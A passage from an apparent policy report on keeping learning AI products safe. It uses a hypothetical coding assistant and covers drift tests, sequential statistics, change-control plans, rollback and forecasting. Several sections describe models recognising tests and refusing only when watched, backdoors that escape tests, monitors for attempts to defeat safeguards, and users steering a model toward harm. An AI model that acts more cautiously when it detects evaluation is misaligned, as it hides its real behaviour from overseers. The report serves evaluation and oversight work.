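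Comparing updates only with the first version can instead miss a decline that follows an improvement. In another simulation, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. By then, the first version was so easy to beat that the policy let through almost any update. For the coding assistant, suppose that harmful compliance is 5% on day 0 and 2% at a full assessment on day 90. If the company compared later versions only with day 0, the rate could return to 5% without setting off an alarm. The company should compare each update with both the day 0 and day 90 versions and apply the stricter limit.

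Harmful compliance can also creep up more slowly through full assessments. If each quarterly assessment accepts a one-point rise and becomes the new reference, harmful compliance rises by four points a year. A fixed ceiling prevents this, whichever version is the reference.

### What changed since the starting checkpoint?

A single score for how far a model is from the reference version can leave out a great deal, as the published results for Thomson-1.0-Large show. The table compares some of that model's scores with those of the open model it started from.

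| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | +5.5 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | −4.0 |
| Safety and values, average | 71.4 | 83.6 | +12.2 |
| – Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | +45.8 |
| – Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | −6.4 |
| – Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 93.4 | −2.5 |

The safety average rose by 12 points, even though two of its three parts fell, because political neutrality improved so much, as the developers had intended. The smaller falls could be partly chance, but a trigger based only on the average would not have prompted anyone to check. Chen and colleagues identify coding as the only field with mild forgetting.

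Chen and colleagues explain that forgetting in large models tends to be gradual, which makes it harder to detect. During training, they therefore compared each checkpoint with the starting model on CapTrack, a set of tests that takes little compute to run.

*CapTrack* (2026) groups tests by whether they measure what a model can do, what it does by default, or how reliably it follows formats and instructions. After further training, results changed differently across the three groups, and a single combined score hid those differences. For the coding assistant, a fall in refusals would count as a change in default behaviour, even if its ability hadn't changed.

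To limit the computation each check needed, Chen and colleagues used only 10–15% of the examples in each benchmark, chosen to cover different kinds of thinking, and kept a larger, separate set of tests for the final results. The assistant's maker would need a similar separation, because if staff adjust the nightly training until the nightly tests look good, those tests gradually stop being evidence of how the assistant does on anything else.

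### How small a change can a test detect?

Some dangerous failures are rare, and rare failures take a lot of testing. Suppose the company wants to know whether harmful compliance has risen from 1% to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling (the power). The standard formula for the number of prompts per version is

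*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02, this gives about 2,300 prompts for each version. A rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500, and at a million requests a day, that rise would mean 1,000 more harmful answers daily.

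Automated tests can run thousands of prompts, although someone has to write enough different ones and check that the scoring works. Human experts can test far fewer. A panel that tries 50 requests will probably find a common failure but is very unlikely to notice that a rare one has become twice as frequent.

Nightly testing can also produce too many false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give about 18 a year (0.05 × 365), and staff would soon learn to ignore them. The company can keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% by dividing the nightly rate by 365, but the test then needs about 6,400 prompts per version each night instead of about 2,300.

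The scoring has to stay the same too. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined, the agent seemed to stop improving, although its adjusted score rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. An automatic judge can cause the same error if its developer updates it. The company should use a fixed version of the judge, or rescore some old answers whenever the judge changes.

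### Testing every night without false alarms

Sequential testing lets a company check its results as often as it likes and still control false alarms. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains it as a bet against the claim that nothing is wrong. If the claim is true, the bet is fair and the bettor is unlikely to win much, so large winnings are evidence that something is wrong.

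Suppose the claim is that harmful compliance is no higher than 1%, and the company bets that it is 2%. It starts with a stake of 1. Each harmful answer doubles the stake, because such an answer is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%. Each safe answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1,

so the stake doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many nights the company looks. If the true rate is 2%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 770 prompts. If it is 5%, about 120 are enough. Part of the saving over 2,300 comes from treating the 1% rate as known, instead of measuring both versions.

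Ordinary tests lack this protection because they assume the tester sets the number of prompts beforehand. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) found that conventional methods sometimes certified a difference when researchers compared a model with itself. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method whose margin of error stays valid after every question, so the tester can stop as soon as the margin is narrow enough.

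The simple bet has a weakness for long-running products. If the assistant complies with only 0.5% of harmful requests for 100 nights, at 100 prompts a night, the stake falls to almost nothing. If compliance then jumps to 2%, the stake takes about six months to grow back enough to trigger the alarm.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends methods for detecting when a change happens. In the simplest, the company resets the stake to 1 whenever it falls below that. The stake no longer shrinks during quiet periods, but false alarms will now happen eventually, so the company has to choose how often it can tolerate them. To average at least a year between false alarms, it can set the alarm to go off when the stake reaches 36,500, the number of prompts in a year. A rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 27 nights to detect, and a jump to 5% takes four or five.

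*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for comparing a changed model with its reference. Both models get the same prompts, their answers are scored automatically, and a small neural network is trained to bet on any difference between the two sets of scores. The company chooses how large a change to tolerate, and the test limits the chance of a false alarm when the change is smaller than that.

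They tried it on toxic language. After fine-tuning had removed the safety training from three small open models, the test detected even the least altered checkpoints almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. When they trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, toxicity rose, and a strict version of the test detected all five changes. The most toxic of these models was trained on a set that included turning code into text and detecting stereotypes. It was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less, so the developer's intentions would have been a poor guide to which update needed testing.

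Richter and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the tolerance. They measured how far a model's scores moved when only its sampling settings changed, and treated any larger change as drift. A company that picked a much looser tolerance would detect almost no drift, so a drift limit means little unless the company publishes the tolerance and the reason for it.

The guarantees depend on the prompts. If the company reuses the same 100 every night, an unchanged model may repeat the same mistakes, and each repeat would wrongly count as new evidence. *RADE* recommends keeping a fixed set, which is good for showing which answers changed, alongside a fresh one, which is better for the statistical alarm. Fresh prompts vary in difficulty, so it helps to run the reference version on them too. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that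 standard methods for controlling errors over many updates work only if the data keep coming from the same source in the same way. That condition doesn't hold for attackers' requests.

### New tools, permissions and incidents

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes combining capability triggers and drift triggers with "component triggers", which call for re-evaluation when a component of the system changes. The components include instructions, tools, filters, the amount of computation per answer, and the routing that determines which model handles a request. A company knows when it gives a model a new tool, for example, so it can act on a component trigger without any statistics.

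Not every change needs a full assessment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, recommends that developers analyse a change's likely impact before deciding how much to test. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change in what the robot is allowed to do, or in the hazards around it, may need a new evaluation of the whole system. The same approach would suit a coding assistant, where a new colour theme would not need a safety test but permission to run its own code on a customer's servers would.

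A developer could avoid a component trigger by granting access gradually, in steps too small to set it off. As with drift, the remedy is to compare the current permissions with those at the last full assessment. This comparison doesn't work for stored memory, because its contents keep changing after the developer has approved the feature.

Incidents can expose failures that nobody thought to test for. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI had no test for. But Zhang and Esposito point out that only some people who experience a failure report it, and that share can change as the users change. Someone who asks for malware and receives it won't complain. Harm can also appear very late, as with the vulnerable code that attackers exploited 180 versions after the assistant wrote it.

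### A two-stage design

The coding assistant's maker could use cheap checks every night to decide when to carry out a full assessment:

1. Before each update goes live, the company tests it against the last fully assessed version on exploit problems, malware requests and harmless security questions. It uses both fixed and fresh prompts.
2. If a sequential test raises an alarm or the assistant passes a fixed limit, the company stops updating, keeps an earlier acceptable version in service and begins a full assessment.
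3. The company also carries out a full assessment once in every 90 days, and after any major new permission or serious incident, even if the nightly checks look normal.

If updates continued during the assessment, it would describe a model that users no longer have. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automatic comparisons take days, while tests of whether a model can overcome a specific obstacle to causing serious harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The Forum suggests running realistic attack simulations periodically instead of for every model because they are so expensive.

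If a full assessment costs 500 times as much as a nightly check, a year of nightly checks plus four scheduled and two unscheduled full assessments costs as much as 3,365 checks. Running a full assessment every night would cost the equivalent of 182,500 checks, about 54 times as much.

The alarm would come later than the company might expect, though. Suppose harmful compliance rises steadily from 5% on day 0 to 25% on day 180, passing 10% on day 45. If the company tests 100 malware requests a night, bets on 15% against a limit of 10%, and wants at least a year between false alarms, the alarm sounds at about day 85, when compliance is over 14%. A company seriously worried about 10% should therefore set its alarm limit well below 10% or test more prompts each night.

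Richter and colleagues propose their test as a screen before a full evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum was more cautious. In April 2025 it reported that some developers were exploring ways to assess one checkpoint fully and then use automatic measures to confirm that later ones stayed within acceptable bounds, but that these techniques were "not yet reliable". Until they are reliable, a normal result from the nightly checks should count as weak evidence of safety, and the 90-day assessment should be mandatory.

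Evaluation awareness is the most serious difficulty. Astra and Composer could sometimes detect that they were being tested, and Barez describes how a learning model might become more cautious in test-like conversations without anyone intending it. Suppose that on day 0 the assistant recognises no tests and complies with 2% of harmful requests. By day 180 it complies with 10% in real use, but it recognises 80% of the tests and refuses every harmful request in those. The measured rate is still 10% × 20% = 2%.

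Comparison with the reference version doesn't solve this, because it would cancel out only a constant level of awareness of being tested, and here that awareness has grown along with the danger. More prompts would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. The company could hide tests among ordinary sessions, keep test conversations out of the nightly training data, and compare test results with a sample of real requests. A widening gap between the two would itself be a reason for a full assessment. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good automatic score for deception or deliberate underperformance. Their test would also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular signal.

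The nightly checks can also miss abilities they don't test. If the assistant became good at planning whole attacks on networks, its scores on small exploit problems might hardly change. The 90-day assessment limits how long such an ability can go untested. If the ability appears at a random time and the assessment always takes place at the end of the 90 days, the average wait is 45 days. But a fixed date is easy to prepare for. If somebody outside the product team picks a random day within each 90-day period, the average wait rises only to about 53 days, and the company can't time the release of a more cautious version to coincide with the assessment. Even a full assessment covers only the dangers its designers have thought of, so there should be a way to add tests in response to incidents and outside research.

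Outsiders currently have no way to confirm that a developer follows such a design. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models through an API. All nine used dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one evaluated for safety. Six had terms of service that restricted or could discourage benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest. These researchers could then run their own drift tests and notice changes that should have triggered a re-evaluation by the developer.

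## What must be settled before a deployed model is allowed to learn?

Most safety frameworks require a developer to have safeguards in place before it deploys a dangerous model. If a model becomes dangerous while people are using it, as the coding assistant did on night 120 in the earlier example, its developer has already missed that deadline, and even a good re-evaluation trigger comes too late to meet it.

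How long users then have a dangerous model without adequate protection depends on how quickly the company notices and responds:

exposure = days to notice + days to respond.

Suppose the nightly checks take 10 days to raise an alarm, and the company needs another 60 days to build and test new filters. If it keeps serving the latest version throughout, the exposure lasts 70 days. The company can shorten this by installing safeguards early, stopping the learning well below the threshold, holding back every update until it passes tests, or keeping an older version ready. Whichever it chooses, it has to prepare before the learning starts.

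### Safeguards for abilities the model doesn't have yet

On day 0, the company could install the safeguards the assistant would need at the highest level of capability it could plausibly reach before the next full assessment. Nobody would then have to notice when the assistant crossed the threshold.

Leading developers already apply safeguards without proof that a model needs them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In its February 2026 system card, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity as a precaution.

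With Astra, OpenAI tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, 25 days before it confirmed that the model had them.

In all three cases, the doubt was about what an existing model could do. The coding assistant's maker also has to estimate what its model could learn later. It could train a private copy on exploit code, more intensively and for longer than the product will train in the next 90 days, and then test what the copy can do. If the copy stays below the threshold, the real assistant probably will too, since its users mostly accept ordinary code. This is only an estimate, because a different mixture of data might teach the model more. The company would also have to guard the copy as carefully as any other dangerous model.

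Early safeguards get in the way of harmless work. Suppose the assistant receives a million requests a day, 500 of them from people who want exploits for an attack. A filter that stops 95% of these and wrongly stops 1% of everything else blocks 475 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable once the assistant can write good exploits, but on day 0 it mostly can't. OpenAI accepted a similar tradeoff with Astra, warning that its extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including some long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

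The company must also ensure that the learning cannot gradually weaken the safeguards. The model's refusals depend on its weights, which change every night, so the company would have to rely mainly on separate filters, access limits and monitoring.

### A margin below the threshold

Another option is to stop the learning while the assistant is still clearly below the threshold. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests worked on this principle, with a margin for whatever a model might gain before the next test. For a model in service, the margin also has to cover the company's response time and errors in the test:

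stopping level = danger level − daily gain × (days to notice + days to respond) − test error.

In the earlier example, the assistant solves 10% of the exploit problems on day 0, gains 0.2 points a day and becomes dangerous at 40%. With 10 points allowed for test error, the stopping level is

40 − 0.2 × (10 + 60) − 10 = 16%,

which the assistant reaches on day 30. But if the company can halt the nightly training as soon as the alarm sounds, the assistant gains nothing during the 60 days of work on the filters. The stopping level is then 40 − 0.2 × 10 − 10 = 28%, which the assistant reaches on day 90. A reliable off switch for the training therefore gives the company 60 more days of learning.

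The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes steady progress, when a sudden jump could exceed the margin. Anthropic had trouble predicting its sixfold buffer, and the simulated customer-service agent got worse suddenly.

### Holding updates back until they pass

The most direct solution is to test every update before users get it, as Cursor does with Composer.

Testing time limits how often the model can be updated, because each update has to go live before the company can collect data for the next one. Nightly updates can continue if the tests take three hours, but the company can make only about 13 updates a year if they take the EU Code of Practice's 20 business days. In practice, the company can hold every update only for quick checks, and any problems those checks miss will go live with the update.

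A staged release can catch some of the rest. If the company gives each new version to 1% of users first, that version handles 10,000 requests on its first day. A fault that appears once in 5,000 requests has about an 86% chance of appearing at least once that day, while only 1% of users are exposed to it. Somebody still has to recognise it as a fault, and users may not, since the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release liked it.

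*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited trial among OpenAI's staff in which a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. For Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

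Weight updates are easier to hold back than stored memories because they arrive in batches, while a note that an agent saves usually takes effect at once. The company could keep new notes in a separate store until an automatic check approved them, but the agent would then temporarily forget things its user had just told it.

### Keeping an older version ready

Rollback means putting an earlier version back into service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If a company is slow to notice a problem, noticing sooner can prevent more harm than rolling back faster. Suppose a bad update causes 1,000 extra harmful answers a day, and the company notices after 10 days. The total is 11,000 if the rollback takes 24 hours and about 10,040 if it takes one hour. Noticing after five days instead of 10 would prevent 5,000.

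The company also has to decide in advance how far to roll the model back. The previous night's version may be fine after a sudden fault, but after months of gradual drift it is almost as bad as the current one, and the company may have to return to the last fully assessed version. Staff have a reason to hesitate, because this erases everything useful the assistant has learned since. The old weights may also behave differently with newer instructions, tools and filters, so the company should store each version's own set with its weights and practise the switch.

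### How medical regulators approve changes in advance

Medical-device regulators have already written rules for products that change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer whose software improves every few weeks would have to apply constantly.

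The FDA suggested an alternative in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The manufacturer describes its future changes to a device in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again each time.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should include. The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance in August under the same title, with the same three-part plan. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), recommends a nearly identical structure.

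The FDA's example scenarios include software for patient monitoring, ventilator settings and skin lesions. To see how the parts fit together, suppose a manufacturer sells software that marks suspicious moles in photographs.

In the *description of modifications*, the manufacturer lists the changes it wants to make. It might plan to retrain the model on new photographs so that it finds more melanomas, and to accept photographs from a second make of camera. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states whether software will make each change automatically, whether every device will get the same change, and how often it expects to make changes.

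In the *modification protocol*, the manufacturer explains how it will make and check each change:

- **Data:** where new photographs will come from, who will label them, and how the manufacturer will keep test photographs out of the training.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will start a round of retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
- **Evaluation:** the tests, the statistical methods and the pass marks, all fixed beforehand.
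- **Updates:** how users will receive the change and learn about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards.

The FDA wants the evaluation to compare the modified device with both the original and the last modified version. This is close to the remedy for bio-creep that Feng and colleagues tested in their simulations. The manufacturer should also commit to recording any failure it can't resolve and to abandoning the change.

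In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. IMDRF also suggests considering how one change might affect another and what risks the updating process creates. The retrained mole software might pass its tests on photographs from the old camera, and the new camera might pass with the old model, but the retrained software and the new camera could still work badly together. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o failed similarly when combined.

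A manufacturer can't easily loosen its plan later, because the FDA expects most revisions to need a new review. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

American law also limits drift from one product to the next. Many manufacturers get a new device authorised by showing it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. They can use a changed version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

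The FDA is more tentative about devices that learn automatically. It will consider plans for them, but it calls this an evolving area and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. IMDRF expects plans to require longer preparation and more complex reviews, and suggests that a manufacturer worried about delaying its launch could submit the plan with its first change instead.

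### The EU rule on planned changes

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and education. Before such a system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system isn't substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the assessment must also have covered the change.

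Under these rules, a new operating system can require a new assessment if it may affect compliance, while months of planned learning may not require one. This difference makes sense if the provider has set limits on the learning and tested how the system behaves near them. But neither text specifies how precise the plan must be, and a provider might try to cover almost anything by writing that the system will adapt to its users. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies that adopted the Act early also found the definition of a substantial modification vague.

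Providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a vague plan might go unchallenged until a regulator investigates. The FDA's arrangement is stronger on this point because a manufacturer must first convince an outside reviewer.

### Why a plan is harder to write for a general model

The mole software takes one kind of input and produces one kind of result, and a biopsy can show whether that result was right. Its maker can count the melanomas it finds and the healthy moles it flags by mistake. A change plan must keep a device within its intended use, which for this product can be described in one sentence.

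A general model has no such boundary. The FDA expects tests to cover any requirement that a change might affect. Because a general model's abilities share the same weights, a change could affect anything from how well it handles Spanish to whether it will explain nerve agents.

Every extra test also makes a false failure more likely. If the company checks two independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model fails at least one of them about 10% of the time. With 200 measures, the chance of passing all of them is

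0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

so the company would reject nearly every harmless update. It could make each test less sensitive, but it would then need many more prompts to detect the same real changes.

The two kinds of plan would also serve different purposes. A device manufacturer mainly has to show that its product still works for the intended patients. AI safety frameworks largely address uses the developer never intended, which a list of planned improvements doesn't cover. A plan for a general model therefore needs limits on harmful abilities and behaviour that nobody was trying to change.

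A coding assistant is somewhere in between. Its maker can describe its purpose and most of the requests it gets in a few lines, although the underlying model can do much more. It is a reasonable candidate for a change plan, while a general chatbot that learned every night would be a much harder case.

### OpenAI's controls on training

A developer can also set conditions for the training itself. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the first warnings about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, when its new requirements were in place.

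Under the new rules, OpenAI isolates training tasks that run untrusted code and limits their access to the internet. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automatic monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

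A product that learns could use the same default. An unresolved alarm would stop the nightly updates without anyone first having to prove that the assistant had become dangerous. However, OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored model.

It would also miss part of the coding assistant's problem. OpenAI's monitors look for dangerous actions, such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. They might well detect an assistant that broke into another company's servers, but they are less suited to detecting one that refuses slightly fewer malware requests each week.

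The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for starting safeguards during training. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. That is the company's own judgement, but it suggests that OpenAI had the protections and applied them too late in the process.

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers document their safety argument before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and eventually turn it into a full safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use safety cases to justify their decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy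 it. It counted fine-tuning as development, which puts the coding assistant in both stages every night.

The assistant's safety case would have to support a harder claim than a frozen model's, because it would have to cover every checkpoint the training could produce instead of just one. The company would have to argue that each checkpoint would either be safe enough or fail a test before users got it.

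### A change plan for the coding assistant

The table is a short plan that the assistant's maker could adopt on day 0. The numbers are invented and build on the earlier examples.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | One weight update a night, trained on accepted and rejected suggestions, with the day-0 reward and learning rate |
| Outside the plan | A new reward, tool, permission, filter or memory feature; private copies for customers |
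| Limits | The assistant solves at most 20% of exploit problems, fulfils at most 8% of malware requests and refuses at most 10% of harmless security questions |
| Tests before each update | Exploit problems, 1,000 malware requests and 1,000 harmless questions, with results compared with day 0 and the last full assessment |
| Staged release | 1% of users for six hours, then everyone |
| Failed test | Users keep the previous version; a second failure within 30 days stops all learning |
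| Rollback time | One hour to return to the last fully assessed version, with a rehearsal every month |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety, who doesn't report to the product team; any engineer on duty may stop the learning, but only the head of safety may restart it |
| Expiry | After 90 days, unless a full assessment supports renewal |

In the earlier example, the share of malware requests that the assistant fulfils rises steadily from 5% on day 0 to 25% on day 180. It passes 8% on day 27, so learning would probably stop within about a month. The exploit score wouldn't reach its own limit until day 50.

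The company can't simply retry after a failed test, because an update that should fail can pass by chance. An updated model that fulfils 9% of malware requests has about a 15% chance of passing a 1,000-request test with an 8% limit. If the company tested a similar update every night, at least one would pass within ten nights about 80% of the time.

Once the learning had stopped, the company would want to fix the cause, perhaps by rewarding justified refusals. The plan doesn't permit this, because a new reward needs a new assessment. This restriction is inconvenient but sensible, since a reward that looks beneficial can have bad side effects, as GPT-4o's did. If the company expects to need a repair, it can describe the repair and set tests for it on day 0, as a device manufacturer would.

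The plan's main weakness is that nobody outside the company has to approve it. If executives can raise the 8% limit on the day the assistant reaches it, the limit hardly constrains them. The company could publish the plan with a dated list of revisions, so that outsiders would at least see the change. Requiring an independent assessor to approve any looser limit would be better still.

### What rollback cannot undo

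A rollback changes only what the assistant does from then on. Malware it has already written stays on the attacker's computer. The vulnerable code a programmer accepted on day 120 stays in the customer's product until somebody finds it, so the company also needs its session records to work out whom to warn. A thief who copied the weights on night 130 still has them.

Knowledge can't be withdrawn either. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. If an attacker had learned of the flaws from a public product, they would still know about them after a rollback. The only remedy would be to fix the software before the attacker could exploit it. An agent that acts by itself may also finish an attack before anyone reads the alert.

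The fault can return after the company restores the old weights. Sessions with the bad version remain in the training data, and reusing them might teach the assistant the same behaviour again. The company has to discard or recheck everything it collected since the fault began, which may have been weeks before the company detected it. In a product with memory, the bad version may also have left notes that influence the restored one. Customers who trained their own models on the bad version's answers will have to deal with those models separately.

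The restored version may also be unsafe, because attackers have had time to find ways around its refusals. OpenAI retests its safeguards against attacks that succeeded in earlier testing. The assistant's maker should likewise retest its stored version whenever somebody discovers a new attack. If that version fails, the company has no safe version to restore, so the head of safety also needs the authority to take the assistant offline.

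## Can assessment be continuous?

The coding assistant's change plan relies on nightly checks and a full assessment every 90 days. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez raises the possibility of "continuous certification", which would give regulators a real-time view of a model's behaviour. But continuous assessment can mean at least three things, and a company could do one of them well while neglecting the others.

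| Kind of assessment | What it asks | What the company might learn on day 60 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated testing | How does the current version do on our tests? | The assistant fulfils 12% of malware requests | Anything the tests leave out |
| Monitoring of use | What are people getting from it? | Forty users received working exploit code this week | Abilities that nobody has used yet |
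| Forecasting | Where will its learning take it? | It will probably fulfil 20% of malware requests by day 135 | Changes unlike any the forecaster has seen |

Testing and monitoring show what the assistant is like now or was like recently. In the earlier example, the company needed 60 days to build new filters, so on day 60 it would want to know what the assistant will be like on day 120, which requires a forecast.

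### Rehearsing months of use before release

Pacchiardi and colleagues think evaluators should ideally test a learning system after every change, but they consider this infeasible for a general-purpose system that changes often and differently for each user. They propose studying the trajectory of such a system's behavioural profile, meaning how the profile changes as the system learns. The profile covers what the system can do at a given moment and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses requests.

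Before release, evaluators would rehearse long-term use in a "trajectory elicitation sandbox", a simulated environment in which the system can keep learning. For the coding assistant, they could proceed as follows:

1. They make 300 copies of the day-0 model and give each one a different stream of simulated work.
2. Each copy learns from this work by the same method as the real product.
3. After every 30 simulated days, the evaluators switch off the learning and test the copy's abilities and refusals.
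4. They switch the learning back on and repeat this until each copy has a record of six simulated months.

Evaluators can write the simulated requests themselves, which is useful for imitating an attack. They can also use simulated programmers who react to each suggestion, so that a copy's answers affect what they ask next. If an agent chooses its own tasks, it has to be able to do so in the sandbox.

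The learning has to stop during the tests, or the copy would change while the evaluators were measuring it. So the proposal still depends on fixed versions, 1,800 of them in this example, but each has to stay fixed only for the length of a test. Together, the results would show how often ordinary use makes the assistant dangerous, how much effort an attacker would need to do the same, and whether the assistant's abilities level off or keep growing.

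Some developers might object that they already do this, since they fine-tune models and test them without safety training to see what they could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that those tests leave out information about how people will use the deployed system.

The amount of computation required is a bigger problem. Cursor trains Composer on billions of tokens of user interactions in each cycle. If the coding assistant needs one billion tokens a night, 180 nights take 180 billion, and 300 copies take 54 trillion. That is more than three times the 15 trillion used for a model's original training in the earlier example. The company could use smaller batches, but the rehearsal would then be less realistic. The method looks more practical for an agent that learns by storing notes, because six months of one user's conversations contain far less text.

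### Forecasting what the system will learn

The sandbox records then become training data for a predictive monitor. Each example pairs a copy's state on one day, and the interactions that followed, with the behaviour that evaluators measured later. With enough examples, the monitor could use the real assistant's current state and recent requests to estimate the chance that the assistant will fulfil more than 20% of malware requests in 60 days, without having to predict its weights.

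Pacchiardi and colleagues want these forecasts to be calibrated, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The monitor should also warn when the system is becoming harder to predict or a sequence of requests looks like deliberate manipulation. They expect the sandbox to matter most for accidental drift, because it shows where ordinary use tends to lead, and the monitor to matter most for attacks, because an attacker will choose requests that ordinary users wouldn't make.

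There is little evidence yet on how well continuous assessment works. The preprint is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and its full proposal appears to be untested at scale. It cites research by Bigelow and colleagues, who used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation. That is much easier than predicting the effects of months of changes to a model's weights. A sensible first test would be whether a trained monitor predicts an assistant's later scores better than a straight line drawn through its past scores, which takes almost no computation.

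### Two ways the forecasts could fail

A predictive monitor works only if similar systems with similar experiences go on to behave similarly. Weather does not meet this condition over long periods. Meteorologists understand the governing equations well, but small measurement errors grow until a long-range forecast is useless.

Something similar could happen to two private copies of the coding assistant that start out the same. On the first night, one of them trains on a single accepted exploit. The next day it offers exploits slightly more readily, so users accept a few more, and the gap widens. If the gap doubles every 10 nights, the company can make useful forecasts for about

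10 × log₂(tolerable error / starting error) nights.

Suppose the company's tests can measure a copy's harmful compliance to within 1 percentage point, and the company can tolerate a forecast error of 5 points. The formula gives about 23 nights. Tests ten times as precise would raise this to 56 nights but require about 100 times as many prompts, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts.

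The other obstacle is that a learning system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. A ball on hilly ground rolls into different valleys depending on where it starts, and someone who has only seen it roll into the nearest one knows nothing about the others.

Suppose complaints and corrections pull the coding assistant's rate of harmful compliance back towards 2% whenever it is below 15%. Above 15%, the assistant becomes popular with attackers, whose approval pushes the rate towards 60%. If every rehearsal starts at 5% and uses ordinary simulated programmers, every copy will end up near 2%. But a coordinated group of users could push the real assistant's rate to 16%, and it would keep rising towards 60% after they had left.

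More rehearsals help only up to a point. If all 300 copies end well, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such paths end badly. With 2,000 private copies in service, up to about 20 could still be dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the simulated users resemble the real ones, and an attacker would try to behave differently from them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call it an empirical question whether real systems have either problem. A single pair of diverging copies is enough to show that small differences matter, and a single surprising outcome is enough to show that another end state exists, but no number of good rehearsals can rule out either problem.

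### Systems that are easier to assess

Evaluators may not be able to solve these problems alone, so Pacchiardi and colleagues ask developers to choose learning methods that make a system easier to predict, and they offer four suggestions.

The first is to use contractive updates, which bring copies closer together as they learn. Suppose each update shrinks the gap between two copies to 98% of its previous size, while differences in their data add at most 0.1 percentage points a night. If the copies start out the same, the gap can never exceed

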